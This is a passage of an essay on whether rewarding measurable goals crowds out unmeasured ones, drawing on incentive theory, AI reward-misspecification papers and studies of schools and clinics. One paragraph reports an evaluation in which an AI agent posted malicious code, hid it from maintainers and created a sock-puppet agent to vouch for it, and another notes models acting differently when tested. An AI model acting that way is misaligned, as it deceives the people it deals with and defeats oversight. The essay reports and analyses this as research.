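The best evidence that Pennsylvania's outcomes were hard to measure is Cowell's objection, because he wanted the reform to succeed and needed no pretext. Some opponents made the same complaint. *Pennsylvania School Battle Boils Up*, an article on the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly's website, called the outcomes vague and subjective and predicted that they would make comparing students across schools virtually impossible. Casey's phrase "readily measurable" seems to reflect the same concern.

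Casey's other statements weaken that reading. In November he had asked how schools would measure the outcomes, but also whether values belonged in the regulations at all. In January he told his education secretary that some of the disputed language was "laudable", but that he wanted it removed because the controversy would not die down. He also targeted outcomes that an ordinary exam could cover, such as the knowledge needed to make decisions about disease control, including HIV. Donnelly's examples of the nonacademic goals at issue included understanding the history of racial discrimination in the United States, which a history teacher can test.

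Other parts of the record separate the two explanations more clearly. The department was already measuring tolerance when it stopped in the 1970s. In January 1993 the board also agreed to drop a questionnaire that went with the state test and asked students about topics such as television and breakfast. The answers were easy to record, but parents found the questions intrusive. The arts and humanities stayed on the list of graduation requirements, even though good work in them is hard to score.

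Manno's survey of other states describes a similar case in Iowa, which proposed nine broad outcomes in 1992, including creativity, diversity, environmental responsibility and "life management". Critics attacked the last three as political correctness. By his account they did not attack creativity, though it is at least as hard to measure, and it was lost only because the state shelved the whole plan. In Washington State, legislators deleted the goal of "caring and responsible citizens" after complaints about both vagueness and values, so that case could support either explanation.

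On balance, the Pennsylvania record suggests that disagreement over the goals was the main cause, and that the difficulty of measuring them made them harder to defend. Officials had kept the outcomes vague partly because communities disagreed about values, and that vagueness made the outcomes hard to measure. To define "respect" precisely enough to score, the board would have had to say publicly whose idea of respect it meant.

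Measurement also provoked the opposition. ASCD's article on the values dispute concluded that most people were willing for schools to teach appreciation of others until it became a requirement for graduation. The article was sympathetic to the reform and cited no poll, but the state's later regulations are consistent with its conclusion. The Pennsylvania Code's *Chapter 4. Academic Standards and Assessment* (1999) still gives public education the purposes of preparing "responsible, involved citizens" and helping students to "develop integrity", but it confines assessment to academic standards. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 4.12* brings back the study of prejudice as part of history, so students have to know about prejudice, but the state does not assess whether they are prejudiced.

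The state has since written that distinction into a rule. The Pennsylvania State Board of Education's *Draft Amendments to 22 Pa. Code Chapter 4* reprints a provision that neither state tests nor academic standards may require students "to hold or express particular attitudes, values or beliefs". The rule would still apply if someone devised a better test of tolerance, just as an AI developer could still leave the result of a better honesty test out of a system card.

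Leaving tolerance untested may still have affected what schools taught. Rita Adessa, of the Philadelphia Lesbian and Gay Task Force, warned in 1993 that districts would not teach multicultural education if the state did not require it. She was predicting displacement, and testing her prediction would have meant comparing lessons before and after the change. The fight over Pennsylvania's list documents omission in detail, but not whether teachers then spent less time on what the state had removed.

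## Why would a scored goal push out an unscored one?

Pennsylvania's dispute over which goals belonged on the state's list left open what teachers do about a goal that stays off it. Economists have a standard model for that. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why many employees get a fixed wage, even though earlier theory, which treated a job as a single task, implied that employers should often pay for results. Their explanation was that most jobs combine several tasks, so paying for one also changes how much attention the worker gives the rest. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström described this as part of a move away from models focused narrowly on pay for performance.

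### A teacher with two tasks

One of the paper's main examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which was controversial in the United States at the time. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is mainly about displacement, but they also mention a case of distortion. A ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes answers to the state's basic skills test to improve her own rating.

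A small version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how this works. A teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which a test scores, and effort t₂ into class debates, which nobody scores. She gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of either. The school also pays her a bonus of a for each unit of t₁. Her effort costs her

½(t₁² + t₂²) + g·t₁·t₂

The number g describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, they compete, because work on one makes work on the other more tiring. If g is negative, each makes the other easier, as when pupils who read well have more to argue about in a debate.

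The teacher keeps adding effort to each task until one more unit costs her as much as it brings in. This gives two first-order conditions:

1 + a = t₁ + g·t₂ (basic skills)

1 = t₂ + g·t₁ (debates)

The bonus appears only in the condition for basic skills, so it affects debates only through t₁. The other condition can be rearranged to t₂ = 1 − g·t₁. An increase in t₁ therefore lowers t₂ if g is positive and raises t₂ if g is negative.

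| How the tasks interact | Bonus a | Basic skills t₁ | Debates t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete (g = 0.5) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Help each other (g = −0.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus of 1 ends the debates, even though the teacher enjoys them as much as before, but when the tasks help each other, the same bonus leads to more debates. Whether a scored goal crowds out an unscored one therefore depends on whether the two compete, and we can't tell that just from knowing that one of them is hard to measure.

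Displacement isn't always a loss. In the competing case, total effort rises from 1.33 to 2 as the bonus goes from 0 to 1. A school that considered a unit of debate interchangeable with a unit of arithmetic would therefore get more of what it wanted, while a school that thought either one worthless without the other would get nothing.

The example also assumes that the teacher would hold some debates without being paid for them. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same assumption about teaching higher-order thinking skills, and remark that it matters much more in multitask models than in single-task ones. If she would not, the case where the tasks compete would start with no debates for the bonus to push out. Popham raises the same possibility when he challenges whether schools may never have been teaching responsibility. The example also holds her satisfaction fixed at 1. If being paid for test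 scores made her care less about debates, she could hold fewer of them even where the tasks help each other.

### How large should the bonus be?

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out what a sensible employer would do. Suppose the school values the tasks at B₁ and B₂ per unit. With the costs above, their formula for the best bonus becomes

a = (B₁ − g·B₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(1 − g²))

where r is the teacher's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the test scores. Luck makes her income uncertain, so a noisier test calls for a smaller bonus. With a perfectly accurate test, the formula reduces to a = B₁ − g·B₂.

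In the competing case, with g = 0.5 and a perfect test, a school that values both tasks at 1 should set the bonus at 0.5, and it will keep some debates. If it values basic skills at 1 and debates at 0, it should set the bonus at 1, and its debates will stop. If it values debates more than twice as much as basic skills, the best bonus is negative. Teachers can easily make pupils do worse on a test, so in practice the school would pay no bonus, even though basic skills are valuable and it can measure them perfectly. When the tasks help each other, a school that values both at 1 should pay 1.5 for basic skills, more than the skills alone are worth to it, because the debates improve too.

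A goal might vanish because it is hard to measure or because nobody powerful wants it. In the competing case, neither of the schools that pay a bonus can score debates, but debates disappear only at the school that doesn't care about them. An employer who wants an unscored goal and knows that it competes with a scored one will limit the reward for the scored one. Strong rewards for test scores are therefore a sign that the employer places little value on other goals, hasn't noticed the competition, or believes there isn't any.

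In a stricter version of the model, the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks. For example, suppose a homeowner hires a builder whose punctuality is easy to check but whose attention to detail is not, and the job is worthless without attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to neglect the details entirely, so the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that opponents of test-based pay had recommended the same for teachers.

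They also suggest dividing the work. If one employee does all the easily measured tasks and another does the rest, the employer can pay the first for results without drawing effort away from the second's tasks. A school might have different teachers for basic skills and higher-order thinking at different times of day. But they concede that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker on piece rates may always be able to work faster by taking less care. An AI developer would have this problem too. It could make one team responsible for candour and not judge that team on coding scores, but both teams would be training the same model, and each answer has to be both correct and candid.

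The evidence cited for this model comes mostly from how firms organise sales. In the American electronics industry, firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of using independent agents, where it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold. This fits the model, but it shows how employers design jobs and doesn't show anyone neglecting an unscored task. The studies of schools and clinics come much closer to showing that.

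### Rewards that mention only some of what people want

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied the economics of contracts to AI. No employment contract covers every situation, and they argue that an AI system's reward will be incomplete for equally basic reasons, which better engineering alone can't remove. Human workers fill many of the gaps themselves because they take into account what their community regards as wrong. Most teachers, for example, don't hand out test answers, even if higher scores would raise their bonuses. An AI system would need some technical substitute for this restraint.

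*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how bad the result could be when a reward omits some of what a person cares about. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot's reward depends on only J of them (J < L). The robot changes the world step by step until its reward reaches a maximum, or the reward rises without limit. Resources are finite, so more of any attribute always leaves less room for the others. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.

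Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could increase its reward by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, so the world would not have settled yet.

That might be tolerable if the lowest level were still acceptable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. Suppose that changing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or bad. Then the person's wellbeing will fall below any given level, provided an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the incomplete reward includes. Without that assumption about the world, there is at least one incomplete reward that a robot could pursue to the limit without this guaranteed loss.

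The paper's example is a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The system is rewarded only for revenue and engagement. Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the rewarded pair, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5, so anyone who checked then would conclude that the reward was working. After that, the total falls. When the reward reaches its maximum, revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

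The result depends on several assumptions, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what happens when two of them change. First, if the robot has to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it, and the reward matches what the person wants from the rest, any increase in reward makes the person better off. They admit this is hard to arrange when the list of unmentioned attributes is long and partly unknown. Second, the person can keep revising the reward or switch the robot off. Each round can then leave the person better off if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, and if the reward always covers the attributes that matter most at that moment.

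Revising the reward works only if the person revising it can observe the attributes it leaves out. A developer using this remedy for honesty could leave honesty out of the reward for a while, but someone would still have to check regularly how honest the model is.

The assumption about resources matters most for comparing the theorem with the teacher's case. The theorem assumes that more of any attribute always leaves less room for the others, so the attributes compete once resources run short. The multitask model leaves open whether they compete. In the classroom where g is −0.5, a teacher who cared only about test scores would still put in one unit of debate for every two of basic skills, because that makes the basic skills easiest to teach, so debates would never reach their floor.

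### "Get what we can measure"

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano extended the worry from a single reward to a whole society. Goals that give quick, measurable feedback are already easier to pursue than goals that don't. He argued that machine learning would widen this gap because it searches through huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well. As people hand more decisions to such systems, influence over the future would shift from human intentions to measurable goals.

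He expected the measures to track what people want for a time and then diverge from it. A system that improved policing statistics might suppress complaints and hide police failures, giving citizens a false sense of security. Investors who wanted to do good might be surrounded by advisers skilled at convincing them that they had.

In the multitask model, the teacher gives up debates to make time for the test. In Christiano's story, people could work just as hard as before at justice or honest advice, and even make progress, while systems that pursue measurable goals improved so much faster that their results dominated. A study that found no drop in effort on unscored goals would therefore count against displacement, but it wouldn't refute Christiano.

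He also doesn't assume that developers are careless. In replies to comments on the post, he described people who train a system to act in ways that would look acceptable to humans watching a video of the outcome. He thought such a system would probably avoid killing anyone, but that the videos would still look fine after things had gone wrong in ways too complicated for the viewers to follow. Even so, his median expectation at the time was that people would solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe.

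By November 2026 he was much more worried. In that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, according to Wells's *Driverless* (2026). The measurement argument is only part of the case for this forecast, which also draws on the other half of the 2019 post, about systems that seek influence.

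The lectures did restate that argument, though. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called it a temporary band-aid because it gives the model an incentive to score highly and doesn't teach it to help people. They warned that models were learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request.

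The agent's goal didn't include honesty towards the maintainers, and the agent deceived them to reach it. This illustrates the theorem very well, but it is much weaker evidence that scoring erodes honesty, because one episode can't show that training on scores caused the deception. An older model might have behaved better only because it wasn't capable of carrying out the scheme.

Christiano also said that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A regular check on an unscored quality is therefore useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is checking. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published a few days later, Patel (2026) summarises him as still believing that better graders and repairs to faulty rewards will help for the next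 few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

### Objections to Christiano's argument

The post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* objects that people usually notice when a measure misleads them. Its main example is George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving large optimization problems in the 1940s and later used it to plan his diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and ate sensibly. Computers later transformed many kinds of work, but people still value love and justice, which no computer can calculate.

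Dantzig, however, could read the menu before he ate anything, and it was obviously absurd. An AI agent may act before anyone reviews its plan, and it is hard for people to notice that their own sense of security is false. Dantzig's case shows that people correct errors they can see, which Christiano didn't deny.

Another question in the critique is why ease of measurement should matter more than other limits of machine learning, such as its need for large amounts of data or its weakness at finding causes. One answer is that developers have strong reasons to remove those other limits and can tell when they are succeeding. Progress on an unmeasured goal is harder to see, so it is harder to reward. The critique's remaining complaint, that there was little sign of the predicted failure by the end of the 2010s, is now less convincing because AI systems do far more without supervision.

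Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the original post, doubted that the slow decline could last. He argued that people with AI systems that roughly did what they wanted would use them to build better ones and to undo damage such as feeds designed to maximize clicks. If people had lost the ability to do that, things would quickly get much worse. On this view, AI could also make honesty and judgement easier to measure, which might close the gap Christiano described.

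*Reward is not the optimization target* raises another objection, that a system trained with a reward needn't come to pursue that reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only under demanding conditions, which amount to trying everything often enough. A person who never takes an addictive drug never acquires the habit, however rewarding the drug would be. This makes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem less applicable to real models, because it assumes that the robot increases its reward as far as possible.

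But the objection is only partly reassuring about honesty, because training can strengthen a habit whether or not the model cares about its score. If graders often give high marks to confident bluffing, a model can learn to bluff without wanting high marks, just as a child can pick up an accent without meaning to.

### Do honesty and judgement compete with scored abilities?

The answer depends on the sign of g for honesty and for judgement, which theory can't determine. The sign may also differ between the people who build a model and the model itself. A developer's staff have limited hours and computing power, so a month spent raising coding scores can't go to work on honesty. Their position is much like the teacher's, except that some of their work, such as building tools to find errors in training data, may serve both goals.

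A model doesn't get tired, but two of its goals still compete when a single answer can't satisfy both, for instance when a test gives points for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance. In other cases, the goals may support each other. A model that checks its own reasoning will get more mathematics problems right and be better able to tell a user that it made a mistake. Similarly, a coding agent that can tell when a request is ambiguous should write better programs and better judge when to stop and ask. But a model that can spot its mistake won't necessarily report it, and the same skill could help it hide the mistake more convincingly.

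Pursuing a scored goal could also help an unscored one at first and hurt it later. Children who can barely read can't do much with a debate, so early reading lessons help with both, but later the two subjects compete for the same class time. Honesty might likewise improve with general ability in weak models, then suffer once developers push hard for the last few points on a benchmark. To find out, someone has to raise the reward for a scored task, leave the other rewards unchanged, and measure what happens to an unrewarded quality.

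## What happened in schools and clinics when only some goals were scored?

Researchers have come closest to an experiment on this with American schools under a federal testing law, English family doctors whose pay depended on targets, and village teachers in India who could earn bonuses. Unrewarded work suffered in some of these cases and improved in others.

### Teaching time under No Child Left Behind

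The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required American schools to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. Schools that missed their targets faced sanctions. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a survey of 349 school districts on how their timetables had changed since then. It found that 62% of districts had given more time to English or mathematics, and 44% had done so while cutting time elsewhere. This second group cut an average of 145 minutes a week, about a third of the time previously given to the affected subjects.

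| Subject or period | Districts that cut it | Average cut (minutes a week) | Share of earlier time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social studies | 36% | 76 | 32% |
| Science | 28% | 75 | 33% |
| Recess | 20% | 50 | 28% |
| Art and music | 16% | 57 | 35% |
| Physical education | 9% | 40 | 35% |

Jack Jennings, the center's president, concluded that "what schools are held accountable for is what they put the emphasis on", CBS News reported. The figures support his conclusion, but they don't suggest that being hard to score makes a goal especially vulnerable. Districts cut time for social studies because the law's sanctions didn't depend on it. They were more than twice as likely to cut it as art and music, although a history test is much easier to mark than a painting.

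The survey is good evidence that timetables changed, but weaker evidence that the law caused the change. Officials were describing changes over five years, and there were no districts outside the law to compare with theirs. Minutes of class time also don't measure learning, since a class might learn as much science in less time if the children could read the textbook better.

Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz (2014), in *Under Pressure*, used a better method to isolate the law's effect. Each state set its own rules for passing and failing schools, so a school that was safe in one state could be in danger of failing in another. They compared very similar schools across state lines to estimate the effect of this danger. Teachers in threatened schools felt less secure in their jobs. These schools gave more time to specialist teachers in the tested subjects and less to whole-class teaching. But the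 effects on pupils' enjoyment of learning, and on their achievement in reading, mathematics and science, were positive or neutral.

The critics expected schools to lose goals like enjoyment of learning, so this result counts against their view. But the comparison is between schools under more and less pressure, all subject to the same law. If the law led every school to neglect science or made every school duller, the comparison would not show it.

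### Gains that disappeared on a second test

Schools can also neglect parts of a tested subject. In 1991 the American testing researcher Daniel Koretz and colleagues reported on a large urban district that put heavy pressure on schools to raise scores. When the district switched to a new commercial test, third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, and these pupils scored about half a school year below the last children to take it officially.

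Mathematics had hardly changed in that time. Teachers had apparently learned to prepare children for one test and then for the other, and the children lost on the first what they gained on the second. A reader of the official scores would have seen a recovery. Both tests were supposed to measure third-grade mathematics, so this is a clear case of distortion. It also involves displacement, because teachers took time from the rest of the subject to cover the current test's topics and question formats.

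In a 2005 paper, the economist Brian Jacob reported a similar pattern in Chicago. From the 1996-97 school year, the city held back pupils who failed a reading and mathematics test and put schools with low scores on probation. Scores rose sharply compared with the city's earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils showed no such gain on a separate state test that carried few consequences. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills particular to the city's test and from pupils trying harder on it. He also found that teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies, and that schools placed more children in special education.

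Pupils who try harder on a test may get a higher score without knowing any more mathematics. That makes the score a worse guide to progress, but it doesn't mean the pupils lost anything. Koretz's study of one district and Jacob's study of Chicago are stronger evidence that official gains were inflated than that schools taught less overall.

### English family doctors

In April 2004 the British government began paying family doctors for meeting targets. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, up to a quarter of their income depended on 146 indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients with a recent blood pressure reading. Medical records made it possible to study the work the scheme left out. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 practices in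 England. From 428 possible indicators, they kept 42 for which the medical advice and recording method had stayed stable. The scheme paid for 23 of these but not the other 19.

Care was already improving before the scheme began, so Doran and colleagues projected the trend from the three years up to 2002-03 and measured how far practices later departed from it. They analysed measurements, such as cholesterol, separately from prescribing.

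| Type of care | First year, compared with trend | Third year, compared with trend |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement | +14.5 points | +3.9 points |
| Unpaid measurement | +0.3 (not significant) | −5.6 points |
| Paid prescribing | +4.3 points | +2.9 points |
| Unpaid prescribing | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.7 points |

In the third year, for example, practices tested the cholesterol of 54% of patients with narrowed arteries in the limbs, compared with the 64% expected from the trend. Unpaid measurements fell short of the trend, but practices still carried out more of them in the third year than in the first.

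The result therefore depends heavily on the projected trend. Before the scheme, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had ever had a blood sugar test rose from 25% to 46% in two years. The projection put it at 91% by 2006-07, but the actual figure was 78%. Growth that fast has to slow eventually, with or without bonuses. Doran and colleagues used a statistical adjustment for floors and ceilings, and they checked that the first two years predicted the third well. But that check tested a projection only one year ahead, and the main result relies on one four years ahead. The error in an overoptimistic projection would also grow each year, which could explain why the shortfall appeared only after the first year. Six of the 23 paid activities also fell below their projections. Because the scheme began everywhere at once, there were no practices without bonuses to compare against.

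The unpaid activities also varied. Doctors recorded the weight of patients with osteoarthritis more often than the trend predicted, perhaps because weighing people had become a habit. They gave antibiotics for coughs and colds less often than predicted, which was an improvement.

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*. For care the scheme didn't pay for, they relied only on figures from Doran and colleagues. They took the median of the 19 unpaid activities and got a smaller shortfall, 1.9 points after three years. Other studies in the review had found that patients outside the scheme also benefited, for example by getting more advice on giving up smoking.

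The scheme improved the care it paid for less than the first-year results suggested. The median gain over trend was 6.1 points after one year and 0.7 after three. When the government stopped paying for some activities, the median for those activities fell 12.8 points below trend within three years. Some of this drop may reflect less recording, since doctors may still give advice they are no longer paid to record. The review also cites evidence that blood pressure readings that counted for payment tended to be lower, and were more often right at the target, than readings taken at other times of year.

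The 19 unpaid activities must all have been easy to count for Doran and colleagues to include them. In this literature, the closest thing to a hard-to-score goal is continuity of care, which roughly means that patients see a doctor who knows them. According to Ho and colleagues, patients surveyed before and after the scheme began reported a small but statistically significant decline in continuity. Many practice staff also said in interviews that the targets left less attention for patients' own concerns. This evidence fits the critics' prediction better than the missing cholesterol tests do, but it comes from a survey without a comparison group and from staff impressions.

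In one part of east London, practices later had the chance to leave the scheme without losing money and join a local one that encouraged more holistic care. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) reports that 29 of 36 practices took the offer, and that the change led to a small but statistically significant drop in the old scheme's figures. Those figures don't show whether patients got more holistic care.

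### Bonuses for village teachers in India

The best-designed study of the subject found no crowding out. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a randomised trial in 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress in mathematics and in Telugu, the local language. In another 100, the bonus depended on the whole school's progress, and teachers in the remaining 100 received no bonus. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary.

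After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu. The average lead, 0.22, would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. They were also ahead in two subjects that didn't count toward their teachers' bonuses, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman looked for signs of the inflated gains that Koretz had found. Pupils in the bonus schools gained about as much on new questions as on questions from earlier tests, which teachers could have drilled. They also gained on both mechanical questions and questions that required them to understand a concept. The researchers excluded the two cases of cheating.

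Among pupils who had made the same progress in mathematics and Telugu, attending a bonus school made little further difference to learning in science and social studies. The gains in science and social studies probably arose because children who read and calculate better learn more of everything else. In the second year, pupils in bonus schools did very slightly worse in science than pupils elsewhere who had made the same progress in the paid subjects. This may mean that the bonuses displaced some science teaching, though the overall benefit was larger, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

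The goals that earned no bonus in the trial were ordinary school subjects with their own tests. Someone who agrees with the critics could accept every result and still believe that the bonuses made pupils less curious. But the results do refute the broader claim that rewarding some goals always harms the rest.

### Why the results differ

In the multitask model, rewarding one task reduces effort on another only when the two compete. Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a version of this model to explain their result. An earlier national survey had found a quarter of Indian primary teachers absent on a given day, and fewer than half teaching. Teachers with that much unused time could teach more mathematics without teaching less of anything else. Observers found no significant difference between bonus schools and the others in teachers' attendance or in what they did in class. The evidence of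 extra effort comes from interviews, in which teachers in bonus schools were more likely to say they had set extra homework, held extra classes and given practice tests. Preparing for exams was also close to what Indian schools already regarded as good teaching, so the bonuses didn't take teachers far from their usual methods.

An American elementary school has less slack of this kind. The school day has a fixed length and is mostly full, so an extra half-hour of reading usually replaces something else. Even so, 18% of the districts in the Center on Education Policy's survey added time for English or mathematics without cutting any of the listed subjects. A family doctor also has limited time with each patient. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices concentrated on the patients who brought in money, and that computer prompts during consultations may have reinforced this.

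Two subjects can compete for time in the timetable even when the skills they teach support each other. This could explain why science achievement held up, as Reback and colleagues found, even though science lessons were cut.

This explanation fits the studies rather easily, so it calls for some caution. Anyone can label two tasks as competitors after seeing performance on one of them fall. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers measured slack and overlap first and then predicted which unrewarded goals would decline. Muralidharan and Sundararaman came closest, because the evidence on absent teachers predated their trial.

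Some bonuses have no effect even on the task they reward. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two American experiments, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay did not raise test scores. A bonus that doesn't change scored work is unlikely to take effort away from unscored work. In Kenya, a bonus for teachers did raise scores, but pupils lost the gains once the programme ended.

### What test scores miss when nobody games them

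A test can fail to measure important work even if teachers respond to it honestly. Jackson (2018), in *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, estimated how much individual teachers affected ninth-grade pupils' test scores and behaviours that schools already record, namely absences, suspensions, course grades and whether the pupil had to repeat the year. Jackson used these behaviours as rough signs of qualities such as self-control and persistence, which the tests were not designed to measure.

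Teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour were only weakly correlated, so a teacher who was good at raising scores was not much more likely than others to be good at improving behaviour. The effects on behaviour better predicted whether pupils finished high school. In the working paper, Jackson (2016) calculated that adding the behavioural measures more than doubled the share of teachers' longer-run effects that could be predicted, compared with using test scores alone. He puts the contrast more strongly in *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, his summary for general readers in Education Next, where he writes that teachers' effects on behaviour are ten times as predictive of longer-term success in high school as their effects on test scores.

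*The Effects of Teacher Quality* linked North Carolina's school records to arrest and court records. It reports that teachers' effects on test scores were associated with whether their pupils attended college, but not with whether they were later arrested. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced later arrests.

A school that chose its teachers by test scores alone would therefore overlook many of the best ones, even if no one cheated or narrowed a lesson. But a weak correlation is not evidence of crowding out. If teachers could raise scores only by neglecting behaviour, we would expect the two effects to be negatively correlated, unless some teachers were better at both. Jackson's result is closer to the independent case in the multitask model, where rewarding one task does not affect the other.

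The measures of student behaviour are informative partly because little depended on them, so rewarding teachers for improving them could make them less reliable. A school can halve its suspensions by punishing the same behaviour less severely, and a teacher can raise course grades by marking the same work more generously. Popham's example of children choosing mathematics in their free time had the same weakness.

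### Creativity and character get tests

Creativity came first on Tam's list of qualities that outcomes could not capture. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested creative thinking in more than sixty education systems as part of PISA, its international assessment of fifteen-year-olds. It defined creative thinking as the ability to produce, evaluate and improve ideas that can lead to original and effective solutions, new knowledge or imaginative expression. Pupils wrote titles for an illustration, designed a poster and suggested ways to deal with social and scientific problems. In some tasks they had to give several different ideas, in others a single original idea, and in others an improvement to someone else's idea.

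Trained markers scored the answers against a guide. For originality, the guide listed the conventional themes that pupils had used in trials. An answer earned full credit if it fitted the task and either avoided those themes or treated one in an unusual way. For example, if most pupils gave a drawing of an umbrella a title about rain, a title about a giant's lost hat would score well, as long as it suited the drawing.

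This is close to the approach that Combs's argument against defining creativity left open, although the guide limits what markers can recognise. An idea can be rare without being good, and a theme that is common in one country may be unusual in another. The tasks are also short, so they give little evidence of whether a pupil would stay with a difficult idea for a month.

Scores for creative thinking had a correlation of about 0.67 with scores in mathematics, which means the two share about 45% of their variation (0.67 squared). PISA's mathematics and reading scores are more closely correlated, at around 0.8, so the creativity test does not merely repeat the mathematics test. However, part of the variation that the creativity and mathematics scores don't share is measurement error, and some of the overlap may come from the reading and writing that both tests require. The correlation does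 not show how much of the rest is creativity.

Pupils and teachers gain nothing from a high score on PISA's creative thinking test, so its record is little guide to how well it would work if scores had consequences. If a ministry tied school funding to the results, teachers could give pupils lists of unusual themes to use in their answers. A government can also leave a goal unmeasured when a test for it exists, as England did in 2022 when it took part in PISA's other tests but not this one.

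Vermont had tried to score open-ended work thirty years earlier. From the 1991-92 school year, pupils in grades 4 and 8 collected their writing and their solutions to mathematical problems in portfolios, which teachers rated on several criteria. One of the writing criteria was "voice or tone", which few standardised tests of the time would have attempted to score. Koretz led an evaluation of the programme by RAND, an American research institute. In the first year, a pupil's score depended heavily on which teacher read the work. When two teachers rated the same portfolio, their scores on a single criterion had an average correlation of only about 0.33 to 0.43, depending on the subject and grade.

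One reason was that pupils' portfolios contained different tasks, so raters had to apply the same general criteria to a poem and a book report. Agreement in mathematics improved the following year, but writing remained a problem. Vermont could have required everyone to do the same tasks, but that would have removed much of what made portfolios attractive. The scores were too unreliable to compare schools fairly. Even so, the programme seems to have changed teaching in the way its designers wanted, since many mathematics teachers said they had begun to spend more time on problem-solving.

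This result doesn't fully support either side of the old debate. Popham wanted evidence that teachers were achieving their aims, and the portfolios did not supply it reliably. Scoring also apparently broadened teaching, when critics had feared it would narrow it. But the evidence for this comes from teachers' own reports, and the teachers knew what the state hoped to hear.

In 2015 the psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager reviewed ways of measuring personal qualities such as self-control, gratitude and grit. They thought existing measures were useful for some research but not for judging schools. Questionnaires are the cheapest method, but pupils can easily give the answers they think adults want. Even honest answers may mislead because people judge themselves against those around them. A girl at a demanding school may call herself lazy for doing an hour of homework, while a boy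 at a relaxed one calls himself hard-working for doing twenty minutes. A school that raised everyone's standards could therefore see its questionnaire scores fall.

Duckworth and Yeager also considered tasks that test a quality directly, such as asking a child to work on dull problems while a game is available on the same screen. These tasks avoid the problem of self-description, but a child may do well simply because he dislikes the game, and the task becomes less informative once children have practised it. Teachers' ratings draw on months of observation, but teachers differ on what counts as self-controlled.

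Despite the warning, a group of Californian school districts went ahead with plans to include pupils' answers about such qualities in their ratings of schools. Duckworth, the researcher best known for the subject, publicly opposed the idea in 2016. This case helps in deciding why goals disappear, because the districts badly wanted a hard-to-score goal and included it despite the difficulty.

### The missing studies of outcome-based education

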